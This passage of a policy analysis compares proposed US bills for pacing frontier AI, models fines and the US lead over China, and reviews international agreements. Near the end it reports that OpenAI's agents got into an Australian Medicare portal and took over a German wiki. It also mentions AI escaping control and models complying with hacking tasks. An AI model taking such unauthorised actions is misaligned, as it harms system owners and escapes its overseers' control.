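A law ordering every developer to stop at a certain threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem because, as Felstead explains, obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests, and let the government block dangerous models.

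| Proposal | What sets it apart | Could it make developers slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Only by blocking models the government finds dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | It could delay releases, but approval alone would not slow research inside a company |
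| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for what models do to third parties, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Yes, if the government chose to set the limits |

Only the SAFE AI Act would give the government direct power over the pace of development. It is also the closest of the three to Amodei's outline, which includes testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, developers would make as much progress on well-specified tasks in that time as they used to make in three years. The draft had only one Republican backer, and any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

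Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would be most useful against misuse by customers. It would do less about recursive self-improvement, which doesn't require a release. The power to block dangerous models might cover self-improvement too, if it applied before release.

A binding law could restrain developers that no voluntary agreement would cover. The earlier two-developer game shows roughly how large the fines would need to be. At the lower level of danger, each developer raced whatever its rival did. An immediate and certain fine of more than 27 percent of the prize would make going slowly the better choice in every case. If the regulator caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to be more than 54 percent. At the higher level of danger, developers already want to slow down if their rivals do, so a certain fine of just over 15 percent would be enough.

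So shared concern makes a law easier to enforce as well as to pass. But even 15 percent of the prize is an enormous fine, and the power to stop a training run would probably deter companies better. The government showed with the summer's export controls that it can restrict models. A speed limit would be harder to apply than an export ban, because the regulator would first need a measure of capability that companies could not easily dispute.

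### Would a slowdown protect the largest companies?

Critics fear that the leading developers would use safety to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, although they also want safety talks held under a suitable structure. The administration expresses the same suspicion with the phrase "moat-digging".

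Rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends it. Suppose audits and safety staff cost every developer $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. A private agreement could be worse, because the companies making it would write the terms and could choose a safety test that only they had the computing power to pass.

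Congress could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models. Most start-ups would then be exempt, and those close behind the leaders would gain time to catch up. A public regulator could also set the terms itself, so that rivals never had to negotiate them. Any antitrust protection could expire automatically and cover only delays that an outside evaluator had linked to a specific danger.

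A slowdown can't fully satisfy both the critics who worry about monopoly and those who worry about safety. If everyone has to slow down equally, the leaders keep their lead. If only the leaders have to slow down, other companies can overtake them, and the new leader may be less careful. Regulators could extend the limits to any company that reaches the frontier, but only where their law applies.

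## What if some developers do not join?

If Congress set a speed limit, OpenAI and Amazon would have to obey it, but Moonshot and Z.ai, two leading Chinese developers, would not. Amodei thinks this limits how far anyone else can slow down. He wrote in September that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. He expects Chinese projects to run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If those projects avoided disaster, he thinks they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

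### How much delay a lead can buy

Suppose the leaders are three months ahead and both groups are progressing at the same rate. If the leaders then halve their pace while the followers keep theirs, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone in six months.

If developers with a three-month lead slow to half speed, they make three months' progress in the six months before developers who did not slow down catch up. That is a delay of three months, equal to their original lead. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but gains no more delay. Leaders who slowed by only 10 percent would stay ahead for 30 months, but would still give up only three months' progress.

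Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on alignment. A three-month lead can't provide that much time unless the developers behind slow down too.

| Followers' pace after the leaders halve theirs | How long the lead lasts | Delay the leaders gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by a quarter | 4 months | 2 months |
| Stays the same | 6 months | 3 months |
| Falls by a quarter | 12 months | 6 months |
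| Falls by half | It does not run out | No fixed limit |

Followers might slow down without meaning to if they depend on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. If half of their progress came from copying, halving the leaders' pace would slow the followers by about a quarter. Followers who only copied would stay three months behind, but the gap in ability would still halve because the leaders would make half as much progress in that time.

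### How big the lead is

Outsiders can measure the lead most easily with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best of them come from China, so how far they trail the leading models roughly indicates the American lead over Chinese developers.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks for the first day that a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. *Open-weight models* (Epoch AI) collects Epoch AI's own measurements, including one for cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also covers hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks.

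| What was compared | Source and date | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, Amazon's Ergo | Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| General ability, average of the best open models | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | AISI, summer 2026 | 4–7 months |
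| Benchmarks with public questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

Some of the variation comes from when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December because another 29 days had passed. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when Moonshot first offered the model to customers in October, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on Artificial Analysis's main index, with 58 to Kimi's 55. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 seventeen days later.

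The lag also depends on the kind of task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short hacking exercises and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks, though it considers the second result weaker because it is based on fewer simulations. The longer lag on private benchmarks may mean that some developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material similar to the public questions.

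The most relevant lead for a decision about slowing down is the one between the companies' best internal systems, released or not. Raschka warns that developers may have reached a given score earlier with private models. American companies certainly had stronger unreleased models in late 2026, and Chinese companies may have had some too, so the gap between public models could be larger or smaller than the real one.

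The lag at release has shown no steady trend. Raschka counted 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. So followers have roughly matched the leaders' average pace, as the illustration assumed. But if the leaders now improve twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead used to.

### Can the leaders slow the followers?

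佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, disputes the view that Chinese AI progress depended on copying. Some observers had reached that conclusion when Chinese developers released no major flagship model for about two months after Kimi K3, while American companies were strengthening their defences against distillation. But Moonshot, Kimi's developer, had attributed K3's improvement to its own changes in model design, and it then released the better K3.1 Pro despite the new defences.

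That is good evidence against the claim that Chinese developers can only copy. It doesn't show how much copying helps, because Moonshot could have collected useful outputs before the defences improved, and it has an interest in denying that it needed them.

The US government has more direct control over chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them.

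The Business Times (2026) reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot's pace would halve. American companies could then halve theirs without losing ground to it, as in the last row of the first table. But Moonshot may be exaggerating, and the rule requires licences rather than banning all access. Smuggling or better Chinese chips would also weaken the rule's effect.

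### What Chinese officials and developers have said

Amodei's September essay asked Washington to restrict this kind of remote access, as well as sales of chips and chipmaking machines. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry treated the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

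The foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, had spoken more generally on 11 September, the day before the essay. She said China had always supported developing AI for good and firmly opposed attempts to smear it, according to 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026).

*美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), a 虎嗅网 commentary, compared the proposed slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the guest's life was in danger. It argued that China would have to join on American terms or take the blame for refusing. It also warned that if the agreement relied on model tests and monitoring of computing power, existing American standards could become international rules that stopped China from catching up.

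These critics attacked the terms and the motives, but none of them denied that AI could escape control. They were also replying publicly to a rival who had just asked for tighter sanctions, so their remarks are weak evidence of what Chinese officials would accept in private talks. Still, Berkowitz was right to say in September that nobody in China was publicly voicing the same second thoughts as the American chief executives.

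Chinese developers' conduct is more concerning. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, joined the 2024 Seoul promise not to develop or deploy models with intolerable risks. But its GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but it usually complied when the testers asked again. The Seoul promise let each company set its own thresholds, so weak refusals don't prove that Z.ai broke it.

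According to AISI, a developer also can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have copies, and users can remove its safeguards. A company that later came to share the leaders' concern could stop releasing new models but could not recall the old ones.

### What governments have agreed so far

During a state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, and Amodei welcomed them in his November essay. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that over the summer OpenAI's agents had got into a Medicare statistics portal in Australia and taken over a German software wiki. If agents did the same to a Chinese government system, officials there might take it for a deliberate American attack. A hotline would let an American official explain quickly, but it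 would not limit what either country builds.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, the two governments whose agreement a global slowdown would need most.

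### From banning weapons to limiting speed

ABC News reports that Amodei considers a ban on "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI" the most feasible of several kinds of international agreement. Governments could agree, for example, not to make biological weapons with AI or let users do so. No government wants terrorists to have such weapons, so governments would give up little by agreeing. But a ban on use would be hard to enforce against someone running a downloaded model on a private computer. To work well, it would probably have to restrict which model weights developers may publish.

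It would be harder to get rivals to test models for hacking and biological risks before release, perhaps through a global standards body. Governments would have to trust the testers with valuable secrets, and Chinese officials would want to help write the tests. The tests would also miss models that companies use only internally.

A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is harder still. 新智元's *Dario提全球AI限速三步计划！奥特曼马斯克第一时间支持* (2026) describes a possible global cap on how fast AI may do AI research. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make development much safer. He compares the cap to Cold War treaties that limited the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

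The comparison with missile treaties is more useful for understanding motives than for working out how to check compliance. Satellites and inspectors could count missile launchers, but a company can speed up its research with a better algorithm that nobody outside sees. The missile treaties also left both sides with a deterrent they considered adequate. According to 观察者网, Amodei wants any near-term slowdown to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. That is a much less attractive offer to Beijing. He told CBS that he didn't know whether a joint speed limit was possible, because the military advantage of getting ahead is so great, but that countries should try.

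*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get an agreement that binds both sides. The earlier two-developer game supports the first point. At the higher level of danger, joint restraint was worth 0.50 to each developer and racing alone was worth 0.45, so a follower whose share under a deal was only 0.3 would do better to race, unless it considered a catastrophe much worse than losing. Chip controls might therefore be most useful as something to trade. If the United States refused to relax them whatever China did, Chinese companies would gain less by slowing down.

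In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose going further than a speed limit by halting dangerous advances in capability across countries until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. People would keep using today's safe applications. A halt would give researchers as long as they needed, which a lead over other developers cannot do. It would also require the most trust, and Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

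### Do outsiders make restraint futile?

President Trump opposed a slowdown on 13 September because he thinks whoever wins in AI wins altogether. Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. On this view, American restraint would change who builds the most powerful systems without making anyone safer.

That is a serious objection to a long unilateral pause, but a much weaker one to a modest slowdown. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a ratio of ten. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. So if American companies lost their lead during a slowdown, they could speed up again and probably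 regain it.

The computing power would also matter outside research. Suppose China has one unit and American companies have nine, and China uses half a unit for research. If the American companies together also used half a unit for research, they would have 8.5 units left for running AI in the economy and the armed forces, against China's 0.5, which is the 17-to-1 advantage Parrack describes. If four American companies each used half a unit for research, the advantage would fall to 14 to 1.

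China could narrow the gap in research by pooling its computing power in one project. If the United States had nine times China's computing power and five American companies split it equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as that project. Parrack considers this objection and the possibility that export controls fail. Both are reasons to watch the American lead closely while slowing down.

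Racing can also waste time. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. He adds that a lead is "functionally illusory" if a rival can steal the weights or the methods behind them. Time spent on security may therefore protect more of the lead than it uses up.

A system that escaped control in China would endanger the Communist Party as much as anyone else, which gives Chinese leaders their own reason for caution. Bauschard notes that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but also assumes that a Chinese lead would give China's leaders obedient weapons. These views don't quite contradict each other, since Amodei fears loss of control if alignment fails and obedient weapons if it succeeds. But the more likely alignment is to fail, the less a rival gains by developing powerful AI first. It is unclear how seriously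 Chinese leaders take the possibility of failure, though the hotline suggests that they recognise at least some risk of incidents.

In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) thinks Americans who expect pacing to let China win have misread China's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians demanded more missiles to close a gap with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist. Bauschard adds that the fear could bring about the conflict that people fear. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the American advantage became permanent.

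Moonshot and Z.ai would compete for customers whatever Americans said about China, so talk alone didn't create the race. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But Americans influence how threatening their lead looks. A company that promises to use its lead for safety, and lets outsiders check, gives Beijing less reason to hurry than one that promises to make the lead permanent.
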